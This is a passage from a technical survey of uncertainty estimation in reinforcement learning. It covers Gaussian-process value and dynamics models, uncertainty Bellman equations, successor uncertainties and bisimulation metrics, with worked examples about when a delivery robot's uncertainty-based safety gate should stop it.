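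A rule that stops the robot when the variance is high would therefore let it drive to the crossing where it once crashed, because the variance there is low even though the model predicts a terrible outcome. A rule based on a cautious estimate, such as the mean minus two standard deviations, would stop the robot in this case, since that estimate is about −70 at the gate after the crash and 0.8 after the delivery. This works only because the reward includes the crash. It would not protect the frightened cyclists, because the reward doesn't account for them.

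The variance also doesn't increase when an observation is surprising. Before any data, the final reward has a standard deviation of about 1 under the model, so a reward of −100 is strong evidence that the prior or the noise level is wrong, but the variance still shrinks. An engineer who wants to be alerted when the model is wrong has to track prediction errors separately.

Refitting the kernel to the data lets rewards affect the variance. But if the refit multiplies the kernel and the noise variance by the same factor, it multiplies every predictive variance by that factor too. The AUROC then stays the same, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold changes.

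### Random transitions and GP-SARSA

The 2003 model treats the noise in successive equations as independent, which is correct only when transitions are deterministic. If the next state is random, the return from a state s differs from its average by a residual ΔV(s). The noise in one equation is then ΔV(s) − γΔV(s′), and it is correlated with the noise in the next equation because both contain ΔV(s′). Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, accounted for this correlation by setting the noise covariance to Σ = σ²HHᵀ. They compared the two models on a row of ten states, where the agent steps right with a set probability and otherwise left. Both models reached the same low error when every step went right, but the 2003 model converged to wrong values when some steps went left.

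For a finished episode, the corrected model amounts to ordinary GP regression on the return observed from each state. It assumes that the residuals of different states are independent, which Engel and colleagues concede is clearly wrong in most realistic problems. For example, a hundred states along one trip share the same ending. If the kernel treats those states as nearly identical, the variance shrinks roughly as if the robot had completed a hundred separate trips, and a gate based on that variance would open far too early.

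The same paper introduced GP-SARSA, which learns values for state-action pairs. Its kernel multiplies a similarity between states by a similarity between actions. In the experiment, an agent crossed a maze on a unit square in steps of length 0.1, with random deflections of up to 30 degrees and a reward of −1 per step. After 200 episodes it had learned a value map, a variance map and a policy. The paper explains how to explore by picking the action with the most uncertain value, but the agent explored with random moves, so the experiment doesn't test whether the variance improves decisions.

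Exact inference also becomes slow. The matrix to invert has one row per transition, and the work grows with the cube of that number. Engel and colleagues therefore kept a dictionary of representative states, and added a new one only if

k(s, s) − k̃(s)ᵀK̃⁻¹k̃(s) > ν

where the tildes mark kernel values computed on the dictionary alone. The left-hand side is the GP variance at s after noise-free observations at every dictionary state. The algorithm thus already uses a distance-aware gate, though only to decide what to store. In the maze, the dictionary levelled off at 150 to 160 state-action pairs. The researchers also reported preliminary results on a simulated octopus arm with 88 state variables.

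Milica Gašić, Steve Young and colleagues at Cambridge began applying GP-SARSA to spoken-dialogue systems in 2010. In these systems, the state is a probability distribution over what the caller might want. Each training example requires a conversation, so a method that learns from little data is worth some extra computation. *Off-policy reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* (2015) extended GP value functions to learning from another policy's data and derived sufficient conditions on the GP's settings for convergence.

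### Deep kernels

A hand-designed kernel suits a maze better than a camera image, because two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel. A deep kernel, k(h(s), h(s′)), passes both inputs through a network h and compares the resulting features. In *Bayesian Deep Reinforcement Learning via Deep Kernel Learning*, Xuan, Lu and colleagues (2018) replaced the ordinary network of a DQN with a deep kernel model of the action-value function. A later comparison of uncertainty scores for DQNs, covered under direct measurement, includes a deep kernel.

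Deep kernels usually learn their features by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training targets. The log marginal likelihood contains the term −½ log det(K + σ²I). For two inputs with unit variance, similarity ρ and noise variance 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − ρ², which falls from 1.21 when the features are far apart to 0.21 when they coincide. This term therefore favours collapse, and only the need to fit different targets counteracts it. Early in value learning, the targets may be almost equal everywhere, so little stops the features from merging.

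The targets cause a second problem. A DQN-style learner regresses on r + γV̂(s′), where V̂ is its own current estimate, and the GP treats this estimate as a measurement. In the two-state example with no ending, such a regression gives V(1) a variance of 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.09, about a fifth of the 0.48 that GPTD gives, entirely because the regression ignores the uncertainty in V(2).

Both problems continue throughout training. Each update of the network changes the kernel between all stored transitions, and each update of V̂ changes the targets, so the variance describes a dataset and a feature space that have since changed. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's Bayesian regression on a network's last layer has the same problem. Deriving the kernel from a network's architecture instead of its trained weights can keep the features fixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes with Neural Network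 Dual Kernels* (Goumiri, Priest and Schneider, 2020) does this with the kernels of infinitely wide networks, but the kernel then cannot learn which differences between images matter for the task.

### Conservative value priors

Far from the data, a GP's mean returns to its prior mean. In the GP-SARSA maze, true values were as low as about −60 and the prior mean was 0, so every unexplored state looked better than the explored ones. This encourages exploration online, but offline it would send the robot onto the pond.

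Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, set the prior mean low instead. The agent expects every action to have low value unless the logged data provide evidence against this, and it maximizes its posterior mean without subtracting a penalty. They argue from Bayesian decision theory that maximizing expected value is the right criterion once the prior expresses the right beliefs, and that planning for the worst case can greatly reduce average performance. Someone still has to choose a number in units of reward, but it is now the prior mean instead of the multiplier β.

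The theory covers deterministic problems with finitely many states and actions, and depends on whether a state-action pair is supported, meaning that the log contains enough information to work out its value under the given policy. A pair is supported if following the policy from it through the logged transitions leads to a recorded ending or a loop, because there are then as many equations as unknown values. If the path breaks off at an action missing from the log, the values along it are known only relative to one another.

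The theorem states that, for any log and any policy, a low enough prior mean combined with a large enough prior variance gives every unsupported pair a lower posterior mean than every supported pair. The estimates for supported pairs can also come arbitrarily close to the true values. The two-state example shows how the proof works. As the prior variance grows, the estimates without an ending approach

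V(1) = 0.55 + 0.94μ and V(2) = −0.50 + 1.05μ

where μ is the prior mean. Both fall without limit as μ falls. With the ending recorded, they approach 1.9 and 1 whatever μ is. At μ = −10, the missing ending therefore changes the estimate for the gate from 1.9 to −8.9.

A state can be in-distribution and still have an unsupported value. Suppose the robot's recorder always ran out of memory halfway across a bridge. Every state on the approach is in the log many times, and the policy copies the logged actions exactly, but nobody knows what happens at the far end. The distance score on the approach is low, but the value there is unsupported. Conversely, Valdettaro and colleagues point out that an action leading to unfamiliar states can be worth taking if the possible loss from visiting them is bounded and the agent is confident of collecting enough reward before it leaves familiar states. A gate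 based only on distance would wrongly trust the value in the first case and reject the action in the second.

Finding the required prior mean exactly is impractical for large problems. The paper suggests subtracting the lowest recorded reward from all rewards, which makes every value at least zero, and then using a prior mean of zero. This requires the log to contain the worst possible reward. A careful operator's log would not meet that condition, because it would contain no falls through the ice.

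The exact version used an RBF kernel, which falls off with squared distance like the Gaussian similarity in SNGP. It learned mountain car, a small simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, from four expert trajectories. The car reached the goal from all 15 starting states, while a standard value-learning algorithm failed on the same data. The researchers chose the kernel's length scales by looking at the data and adjusted them slightly after test runs. Performance held up when they multiplied the state length scales by factors between 0.25 and 5, but the car reached the goal from only 11 of the 15 starts at a factor of 0.2 and from 13 at a factor of 6.

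The posterior standard deviation was low near the data and high elsewhere, as it should be. But the policy also reached the goal from some regions outside the data, where the model still predicted a low value and high uncertainty. Stopping the car whenever uncertainty was high would have prevented some of these successful runs.

For larger problems the researchers trained a neural network with the loss

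Bellman error + α × average of (Q̂(s, a) − μ)²

The average is over logged states paired with actions from the current policy. The second term pulls the values of those actions towards the prior mean, and the logged rewards counteract this pull where possible. The method resembles that of Bai and colleagues, who added extra policy actions to their ensemble's training data, but it needs no ensemble.

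Across 15 D4RL datasets of running robots, the method averaged 76.9. The best of five simpler methods averaged 68.9, and the same base algorithm without the added term scored 9.0. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. Valdettaro and colleagues tuned α for each dataset, and sometimes μ, by running the finished policies in the simulator, which an offline learner doesn't have. They took the baseline scores from an earlier publication. On the one dataset where they varied the settings systematically, weaker regularization tended to improve the score until training suddenly became unstable, so an operator who sets it slightly too weak could lose almost all of the performance.

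The network keeps only the posterior mean, with no variance or other uncertainty score. It can therefore make a policy cautious, but it gives a gate no signal for when to stop. Its low values can't serve as that signal, because a low estimate can mean either a known bad outcome or a lack of data.

### Gaussian process models of the dynamics

GPs are easier to apply to dynamics than to values, because the robot observes the next state directly. Kuss and Rasmussen's *Gaussian Processes in Reinforcement Learning* (2003) used a GP model to compute a value function in closed form on a problem with two state variables. Engel and colleagues objected that this approach needs a known reward of a special form and restricts the choice of kernel.

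The best-known successor is PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011. After each trial, it fits GPs that predict the change in each state variable. It then passes a normal distribution over initial states through the model one step at a time. Each step generally produces a non-normal distribution, which PILCO replaces with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance. It sums the expected cost over the horizon, uses the gradient of that sum to improve the policy, and runs another trial. On a physical cart, PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum from less than 20 seconds of interaction.

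PILCO includes the model's uncertainty in its predictions, but it treats the model error at each step as independent of earlier errors. If the position error has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, the total error after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10 cm if the errors are independent, but 1 metre if the error is the same at every step. Repeated errors like this are common when the robot stays in one poorly modelled region.

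*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses GP uncertainty in a filter that corrects actions. Suppose a robot is 0.50 m from the kerb and the filter requires that this distance shrink by no more than 20% in one step, so the next distance must be at least 0.40 m. The GP predicts 0.42 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. Two standard deviations below the prediction is 0.38 m, so the filter adds the smallest steering correction that raises this lower limit to 0.40 m. If the standard deviation were 0.005 m, the lower limit would be 0.41 m and the filter would leave the action unchanged. The robot therefore steers earlier when the model is less certain, rather than stopping suddenly.

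A band of two standard deviations contains the true value 95% of the time at a single state, but a guarantee for a whole drive requires the band to contain it at every state along the way. If the band missed independently with probability 5% at each of ten states, it would contain the true value at all ten only 60% of the time.

### What the safety guarantees assume

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a band that holds for all states, actions and model updates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state variable, the true dynamics f satisfy

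|f(s, a) − mean(s, a)| ≤ √β × standard deviation(s, a)

√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(n/δ) )

Here n is the number of state variables and σ sets the noise level. The robot follows only plans that satisfy every constraint and end in a known safe set under all dynamics within the band. Among these, it searches for a plan that would reach a poorly known state under at least one of the possible models. It learns either by reaching that state and collecting data there, or by ending up somewhere else, which shows that the model was wrong along the way. The theorem guarantees that exploration ends in finite time and that the robot satisfies the constraints throughout with high probability.

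Much of this depends on B, which Prajapat and colleagues assume is known. B is an upper bound on the kernel norm of the true dynamics, which measures how sharply they vary. For example, a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the kernel's similarity between the two points. This minimum is 1.4 for two distant points and 14 for two points with a similarity of 0.99, and it grows without limit as the points move together. An abrupt change in grip at the edge of a patch of ice therefore has no finite B under a smooth kernel, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. B also cannot be certified from logged data, because the data give only a lower bound on the norm, and the function may jump between any two measurements.

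The theorem also assumes noise with a known bound, dynamics that amplify small differences by at most a known factor L per step, and a safe starting region in which the robot can always remain and move around. After h steps, the gap between the planned and actual paths can reach the one-step error times 1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹. With L = 1.1 and 50 steps, this multiplier is about 1,160, so a one-step error of 1 mm can grow to more than a metre. The planner must then be extremely cautious unless the model is extremely accurate.

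In simulations of a drone and a racing car, with ten random seeds each, the method's regret was about a tenth that of two baselines. One baseline never updated its model, and the other explored first and optimized afterwards. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds. The implementation represents the band by a finite number of functions sampled from the GP.

### When the dynamics change

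These guarantees also assume that the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a robot has measured its braking distance 100 times at one speed. The first 90 measurements, on new tyres, average 2 m, and the last 10, on worn tyres, average 4 m. With measurement noise of 0.5 m and a weak prior, the model predicts 2.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The true distance is 36 standard deviations away. The variance is low because the robot has braked at this speed so often, and each new measurement lowers it further. If the model used only the last 10 measurements, it would predict 4 m with a standard deviation of 0.16 m.

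In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved an error bound for this situation. The bound adds a drift term, proportional to how much the dynamics have changed over the retained data, to the usual multiple of the standard deviation. The GP's variance does not include this term, and estimating it from the data requires further assumptions about the rate of change. The remedy is to discard old data, either by emptying the dataset at regular intervals or by keeping a sliding window. Shorter windows reduce the drift term but leave less data, which raises the ordinary variance.

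Iten and colleagues tested this with a GP on a simulated pendulum whose motor gradually lost half its strength from the tenth episode. An agent that kept all its data never recovered, while both forgetting methods adapted. In a second test, a remote-controlled car had to park with a drifting turn while its maximum throttle declined from episode 14. After 30 episodes, only the agent that reset its data could park the car; the one that kept everything could not. The agents in these experiments used uncertainty as an exploration bonus, not as a gate. For tasks beyond the pendulum, deep ensembles replaced the GP because GPs scale poorly. The car results therefore support forgetting old data, but they offer little evidence on whether a single model's variance would have been a safe signal to stop.

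## Carrying uncertainty forward in time: uncertainty Bellman equations

Suppose the delivery robot is on a street it has driven thousands of times, but its route leads into a covered market that is not in the log. As on the bridge whose far end was missing from the log, the one-step score on the street is low even though the return is uncertain. An uncertainty Bellman equation accounts for this by treating the one-step score as a kind of reward and adding it up along the path the policy is likely to follow.

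### Deriving the equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from the set of environments that remain plausible given the data. Each has its own mean rewards μ̂ and transition probabilities P̂, and in each the policy has a value

Q̂(s, a) = μ̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q̂(s′, π(s′))

The uncertainty is the variance of Q̂ across these environments. The derivation assumes that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode, and that mean rewards lie in a known range, so every value lies between −Q_max and Q_max. It also assumes that errors about the current step are independent of errors about later steps.

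The variance of Q̂ then splits into the variance of μ̂ and the variance of the sum over next states. By Jensen's inequality, the variance of that sum is at most a weighted average of separate terms, one for each next state. Each term has a part from the unknown probability, which is at most Q_max² Var P̂, and a part from the unknown next value. With P̄ for the average transition probability, the result is

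Var Q̂(s, a) ≤ ν(s, a) + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) Var Q̂(s′, π(s′))

ν(s, a) = Var μ̂(s, a) + Q_max² Σ Var P̂(s′ | s, a) / P̄(s′ | s, a)

The local uncertainty ν depends on one state-action pair only. Turning the inequality into an equality and adding a discount factor gives the uncertainty Bellman equation:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) u(s′, π(s′))

The discount is γ² because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Working backwards from the last step shows that, under the assumptions, u is never below the true variance.

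Suppose γ is 0.99 and the local variance is 0.01 per step on the street and 1 per step in the market. If the robot takes 20 steps on the street and then 30 in the market, u at the start is 15.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.9. If the robot stays on the street for all 50 steps, the standard deviation is 0.56. The one-step score at the start is 0.10 in both cases.

### Adding variances or adding standard deviations

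Suppose the local variance is ν at every step of an endless trip, with γ = 0.99. The equation becomes u = ν + γ²u, so u = ν/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50ν, and the value has a standard deviation of about 7.1√ν. Subtracting √ν from every reward instead lowers the value by √ν(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 100√ν, about 14 times that standard deviation. This ratio equals √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), so it drops to about 4.4 at γ = 0.9.

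This makes penalty weights hard to carry over from one method to another. If each step earns a reward of 1 and the local standard deviation √ν is 0.1 at every step, the value is 100. Subtracting two standard deviations of the value leaves 98.6, while subtracting two local standard deviations from every reward leaves 80. A per-step weight of 0.14 instead of 2 would match the first figure, but only for this trajectory. If all the uncertainty is in the current step, with a local standard deviation of 5, the propagated penalty is 10, but the per-step penalty with a weight of 0.14 is only 0.7. A per-step weight tuned on long, mildly unfamiliar trajectories is therefore much too small for a single very unfamiliar step. The offline method MOPO has this problem because it penalizes rewards step by step.

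O'Donoghue and colleagues give a similar example for bonuses. One action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and another leads to a chain of H rewards, each with variance σ²/H. After n tries of each action, both value estimates have the same variance, σ²/n, but per-step bonuses add up to √H times as much for the chain as for the single reward. In a simulation with H = 10, where the single reward was better, the agent with per-step bonuses took much longer to learn this than the agent that added variances.

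Adding variances is right only if the errors at different steps are independent, which PILCO also assumes. If the robot drives endlessly on one surface and repeats the same error at every step, the true standard deviation is 100√ν, but the uncertainty Bellman equation still gives 7.1√ν, so the supposed upper bound is 14 times too small. The theorem excludes this case by ruling out repeated states. Giving each state a separate copy for every time step removes the repeats, but the agent then can't use what it learns about one copy for the others. A neural network, by contrast, shares features across all steps. PEVI, the pessimistic algorithm for linear models, adds standard deviations because its guarantee has to hold even if all the errors have the same sign.

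### The neural version on Atari

In the tabular case, ν is at most (σ_r² + Q_max²|S|)/n, where σ_r² is the variance of the rewards, |S| is the number of possible next states and n is the number of visits. With σ_r = 1, Q_max = 10 and five next states, this bound is 501/n, so the agent needs 501 visits to bring it down to 1. The crude Q_max term contributes 500 of the 501.

For a DQN, O'Donoghue and colleagues replace 1/n with the square of the feature-covariance score on the last hidden layer, and tune the scale. A second output of the network learns u from the targets ν + γ²u(s′, a′). Its gradients do not reach the shared layers, so it cannot affect the value estimates, and it slows training by only about 10%. They call this version a heuristic because states can recur in Atari games, the policy keeps changing, and the network only approximates the local term and the solution to the equation.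 The local term also inherits any feature collapse in the value network. The researchers consider this an advantage because the agent ignores irrelevant changes in the background, but a gate would miss the pond for the same reason.

Each agent trained for 200 million frames on each of 57 games. As a percentage of human performance, the median score was 79 for the ordinary DQN, 95 with propagated uncertainty, and 126 when the uncertainty output learned from stretches of 150 steps. An agent that received the square root of the same local term as a per-step bonus had a median of 77. The comparison between this agent and the one with a median of 95 is the most direct evidence that propagation helped, though they differed in other ways. The bonus also altered the rewards from which the agent learned its values, and the bonus agent kept making random exploratory moves. The 150-step version had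 a lower mean than the DQN, 440 against 689, but only because of one game, Atlantis, without which its mean is about 325 and the DQN's is about 189.

### Why the equation overstates the variance

Suppose the robot reaches a state s′ with probability p, and its value estimate there is wrong by 5. The current estimate is then wrong by 5p, so a variance of 25 at s′ should contribute 25p² to the current variance. The uncertainty Bellman equation contributes 25p. The excess, 25p(1 − p), comes from the randomness in whether the robot reaches s′, and is zero only if p is 0 or 1.

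Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, proved that subtracting this excess gives the exact variance of the value:

U(s) = γ²[w(s) − g(s)] + γ² Σ P̄(s′ | s) U(s′)

Here V̂ is the value in one plausible environment and V̄ is its average over all of them. The term w(s) is the variance, across environments, of the expected V̄(s′). The term g(s), the aleatoric gap, is the variance of V̂(s′) − V̄(s′) over the random next state within each environment, averaged over environments. Without g, the equation gives the tighter upper bound. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (2019) uses this bound in its method, POMBU, which makes policy updates more cautious using an ensemble of dynamics models. When the transitions and the policy are both deterministic, the gap is zero and the tighter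 bound is exact.

The numbers in their toy example fit a two-stage delivery by a robot. The first stage succeeds with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7, the second with 0.4 or 0.5, and all four combinations are equally plausible. If both stages succeed, the robot earns 100. The four possible values at the start are therefore 24, 28, 30 and 35, with a variance of 15.7. After the first stage, the value is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25. At the start, w is about 5 and g is about 5.6, so the tighter bound is 5 + 0.65 × 25 = 21.3, and subtracting g gives 15.7.

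| Equation | Variance after stage one | Variance at the start | Standard deviation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Q_max = 100 | 101 | 176 | 13.2 |
| Tighter bound (without g) | 25 | 21.3 | 4.6 |
| Exact | 25 | 15.7 | 4.0 |

The local term w − g is negative at the start because it cancels an excess that enters from the next state. The theorem assumes that the unknown transition probabilities of different states are independent and that no state recurs within an episode. However, standard priors for tabular models allow states to recur, and neural networks make the transition probabilities of different states dependent. Negative local terms can then produce a negative variance, so Luis and colleagues usually clip these terms at zero. The result lies between the exact variance and the tighter bound.

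### Results with ensembles

Luis and colleagues tested the equation as an exploration bonus, using five sampled environments or networks. In DeepSea, a grid with L rows, the agent must move right at every row, with a small penalty each time, to reach a reward of 1. At L = 30, random moves would succeed about once in a billion episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the exact equation had lower regret at every grid size than the tighter bound or the plain variance between value functions. It also worked well with only two sampled environments. With neural networks on a simulated pendulum, the advantage was smaller, and an agent that averaged its ensemble without any bonus was a strong competitor.

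In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) report that the local term w in the neural version averaged only about 0.001 in many environments, which made it hard for a network to learn from. They replaced it with the disagreement between critics at the current state and action. This disagreement already estimates the long-run variance, so the equation counts that variance again at every step. If the critics' variance is a constant v and γ is 0.99, the result is about 49v, which makes the standard deviation seven times too large. They therefore call the result an upper bound.

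They then used it as an offline penalty on 12 D4RL datasets, with five dynamics models and a fixed weight of 1 on the standard deviation:

| Penalty | Average score, one critic per model | Average score, lower of two critics per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| MOPO's per-step penalty (own implementation) | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Critic disagreement, not propagated | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Critic disagreement, propagated | 70.4 | 70.2 |

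With one critic per model, propagating the disagreement raised the average score by 14.6 points over using the same disagreement without propagation. The four Hopper datasets account for 85% of that gain, and the average gain on the other eight was about 3 points. Both methods used the same penalty weight, which made the propagated penalty much larger, so the experiment does not separate the effect of looking ahead from that of a stronger penalty. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates removed the advantage, and the agent then did equally well with no explicit penalty. Luis and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight was too high in this setting. CBOP, another ensemble method that does not use an uncertainty Bellman equation, had a published average of 79.3 on the same datasets.

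### The objection from Successor Uncertainties

O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent explores by Thompson sampling, as Bayesian DQN does, but it draws each action's value separately, with variance proportional to u. In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) proved that correct variances are not enough for this kind of exploration. In their test problem, the agent must go up L times in a row to earn a reward, and any move down ends the episode. If the draws at different states are independent and the two actions' distributions are symmetric around the same value, the agent goes up with probability 1/2 at each step, whatever the variances are. Its chance of success is then at most 2⁻ᴸ per episode, or about one in a million for L = 20.

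They also proved that correct variances are not necessary. Doubling every sampled value, for example, quadruples the variances but leaves each choice unchanged.

Their alternative tracks how errors at different states are related. It learns successor features ψ(s, a), the expected discounted sum of the features the agent encounters from (s, a) onwards. If rewards are linear in the features, with weights w, then the value is ψᵀw and its variance is ψᵀΣψ, where Σ is the covariance of the estimated weights. This variance is the squared feature-covariance score with ψ in place of the current features, and computing it takes one network.

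In the earlier log of 99 asphalt transitions and one gravel transition, asphalt scored 0.10 and gravel 0.71. Without discounting, a route with nine steps on asphalt and one on gravel has ψ = (9, 1), and the standard deviation of its value is √(81/100 + 1/2) = 1.14 in units of the noise level. Adding variances step by step gives only 0.77, because it treats the repeated asphalt error as nine unrelated errors. Adding standard deviations gives 1.61, because it treats the asphalt and gravel errors as perfectly correlated.

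Janz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still underestimate the uncertainty, since it treats the estimated transitions as exact. On the test problem, the agent with propagated variances and Bayesian DQN both did no better than random exploration. Successor Uncertainties solved large versions, as did an ensemble that needed about 25 times as much computation. Bayesian DQN had done well on similar problems in earlier work, but there the same action meant "up" in every state, so one lucky draw of weights could solve the task. Across 49 Atari games, Successor Uncertainties beat the published scores for the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43, with a median of 2.09 times human performance compared with 1.07. On Montezuma's Revenge, which is known to be hard to explore, Successor Uncertainties scored 0 and the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499.

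The objection applies only to some uses of the variance. Janz and colleagues concede that propagation is desirable for methods that add a multiple of the standard deviation to the value, because those methods use only the mean and the variance. Luis and colleagues explored this way, and on DeepSea all such agents learned faster than one that sampled whole environments. Penalties and gates make no random draws either, but they need a variance of the right size, so ignoring repeated errors remains a problem for both.

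### Single-model scores that look ahead

The work covered here tests the exact equation and the offline penalty only with ensembles. Researchers have tried distance-aware local terms mainly for exploration. One example is the feature-covariance score on Atari. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) also describes the use of pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has in effect visited a state.

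*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* introduces DEVOTE, a more recent method that starts from fixed random functions g, drawn so that their values at two inputs become less related as the distance between the inputs grows. A network c learns to cancel g on visited states, so the remainder g + c is small near the data and tends to grow with distance from it. An older approach adds g directly to the value network, which puts γg(s′) − g(s) into the Bellman target, where it acts like random noise in the reward. DEVOTE avoids this by training the mean value, the cancelling network and the uncertainty propagation separately. In a simulated cart-and-pole task with a fixed policy, this separation improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and value error at every length scale tested.

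For exploration, however, DEVOTE propagates the absolute value of the remainder with a discount of γ, so a constant remainder e adds up to 100e, as with summed standard deviations. The researchers found that DEVOTE explored better this way than when it propagated signed remainders, which preserve the spread of possible values. Overestimating uncertainty may help exploration, but an engineer who wanted a gate in units of return would have to recalibrate the estimate.

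UVU, a method by Zanger and colleagues, has no separate local term. It uses a fixed random network g to compute an artificial reward for each logged transition, g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the current policy would take next. The value function for this reward is g itself. A second network learns values from the artificial rewards, and its squared difference from g is the uncertainty. If the log covers the states and actions that the policy will reach, the second network can recover g. If the policy chooses an untried action in the third state of a chain, the error e there carries back to the second and first states as γe and γ²e, even though both are familiar.

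Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the squared error matches the variance of an ensemble of value functions. But a single squared error is a noisy estimate of that variance. If the error is normally distributed, its magnitude falls below a tenth of its standard deviation in 8% of cases, so a gate should average over several outputs. In a chain example, Zanger and colleagues averaged over 128 outputs of one model.

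### Stopping now or refusing the route

Suppose one gate stops the robot when the one-step standard deviation exceeds 0.5, and another when the propagated standard deviation exceeds 2. With γ = 0.99 and independent errors, they respond differently to the same trips:

| Situation | One-step score now | Propagated score now | Gate that triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, with the market 20 steps ahead | 0.10 | 3.9 | propagated |
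| Street for 50 steps | 0.10 | 0.56 | neither |
| Endless trip, mildly unfamiliar throughout | 0.30 | 2.1 | propagated |
| Strange surface on the last step of the trip | 1.0 | 1.0 | one-step |

The one-step gate stops the robot at the market entrance, possibly in a crowd, while the propagated gate triggers when another route is still available. But the propagated gate can also refuse a long trip on which no single step is worrying, and it can let the robot onto a strange surface if little of the trip remains. The propagated score also applies to only one policy, so the robot needs a new score if it changes its plan, which is why UVU takes a description of the policy as an input.

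A gate that uses a more accurate variance is not always safer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a detour into an area where the value has a standard deviation of 10. The exact equation adds 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 if nothing else is uncertain. The looser equation adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, for a standard deviation of at least 1. The exact equation correctly measures uncertainty about the average return, but an operator may care more about the rare detour.

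A learned propagated score can also fail at the edge of the data. The target for the last familiar state includes u(s′, a′) for an unfamiliar next state or action, so the network has to extrapolate that value. If it extrapolates too low, the scores of the familiar states leading there will be too low as well. Zanger and colleagues list such underestimation among the open problems of these equations. A perfect simulator would not remove the need for the score, because, as *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) points out, a learned value can be uncertain even when the agent knows the environment exactly. A planner that simulates 20 steps correctly may still end in a state on which its value network never trained.

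The closest test of a long-horizon gate is Zanger and colleagues' offline benchmark of small grid worlds, in which an agent must reject tasks it cannot perform. UVU did about as well as large ensembles with much less computation. Rejecting a task is easier to do safely than stopping a robot that is already moving.

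## Which distance counts: behavioural and bisimulation metrics

An uncertainty Bellman equation propagates only the uncertainty that its one-step score detects, and a distance-based score depends on the chosen distance. Suppose the delivery robot drives up a ramp in a lobby and then along a corridor. Its camera image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. New wallpaper in the lobby changes 6,000 pixels by 0.3 each, a Euclidean distance of √(6,000 × 0.3²) ≈ 23. Removing the ramp's guard rail changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, a distance of only 5. A gate on pixel distance that stops the robot for the missing rail will therefore also stop it for the harmless wallpaper.

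A behavioural metric compares states by what happens next rather than by how they look. Two states are close if they yield similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close.

### The bisimulation metric

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, made this idea precise. In its now common form, the bisimulation metric is the solution of

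d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

P(s, a) is the distribution of next states, and W is the transport distance between two distributions. Moving an amount q of probability from s′ to t′ contributes q · d(s′, t′), and W is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Since d appears on both sides, an algorithm starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

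Bisimulation metrics are named after bisimulation, an older yes-or-no relation in computer science. Two states are bisimilar if their rewards match and they reach each group of bisimilar states with exactly the same probability. A difference of 0.0001 in reward or probability makes two states not bisimilar, just as a difference of 0.5 does. The metric is 0 for bisimilar states and grows smoothly as states become less alike.

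Suppose the ramp gives no reward, γ is 0.9, and the only action is to drive on. With the rail in place, the robot always reaches the corridor, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Without the rail, it falls with probability 0.1 and receives nothing afterwards. Rewards in the corridor and the fallen state differ by 1 at every step, so the two states are 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 apart. Turning one ramp's next-state distribution into the other's means moving 0.1 of the probability over that distance, so the distributions are 0.1 × 10 = 1 apart. Discounting by γ puts the two ramps 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 apart. The wallpaper changes neither rewards nor next states, so it adds nothing to this distance.

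| Change | Pixel distance | Bisimulation distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wallpaper | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing guard rail | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### Why it bounds value differences

Ferns and colleagues proved that |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t), where V* is the value under the best policy. The proof is by induction. Let Vₙ and dₙ be the values and distances after n rounds of calculation, both starting at zero, and suppose that |Vₙ(s) − Vₙ(t)| ≤ dₙ(s, t) for all pairs. Two maxima over actions can differ by no more than the largest difference for a single action, so

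|Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ₊₁(t)| ≤ maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ |E Vₙ(s′) − E Vₙ(t′)| ]

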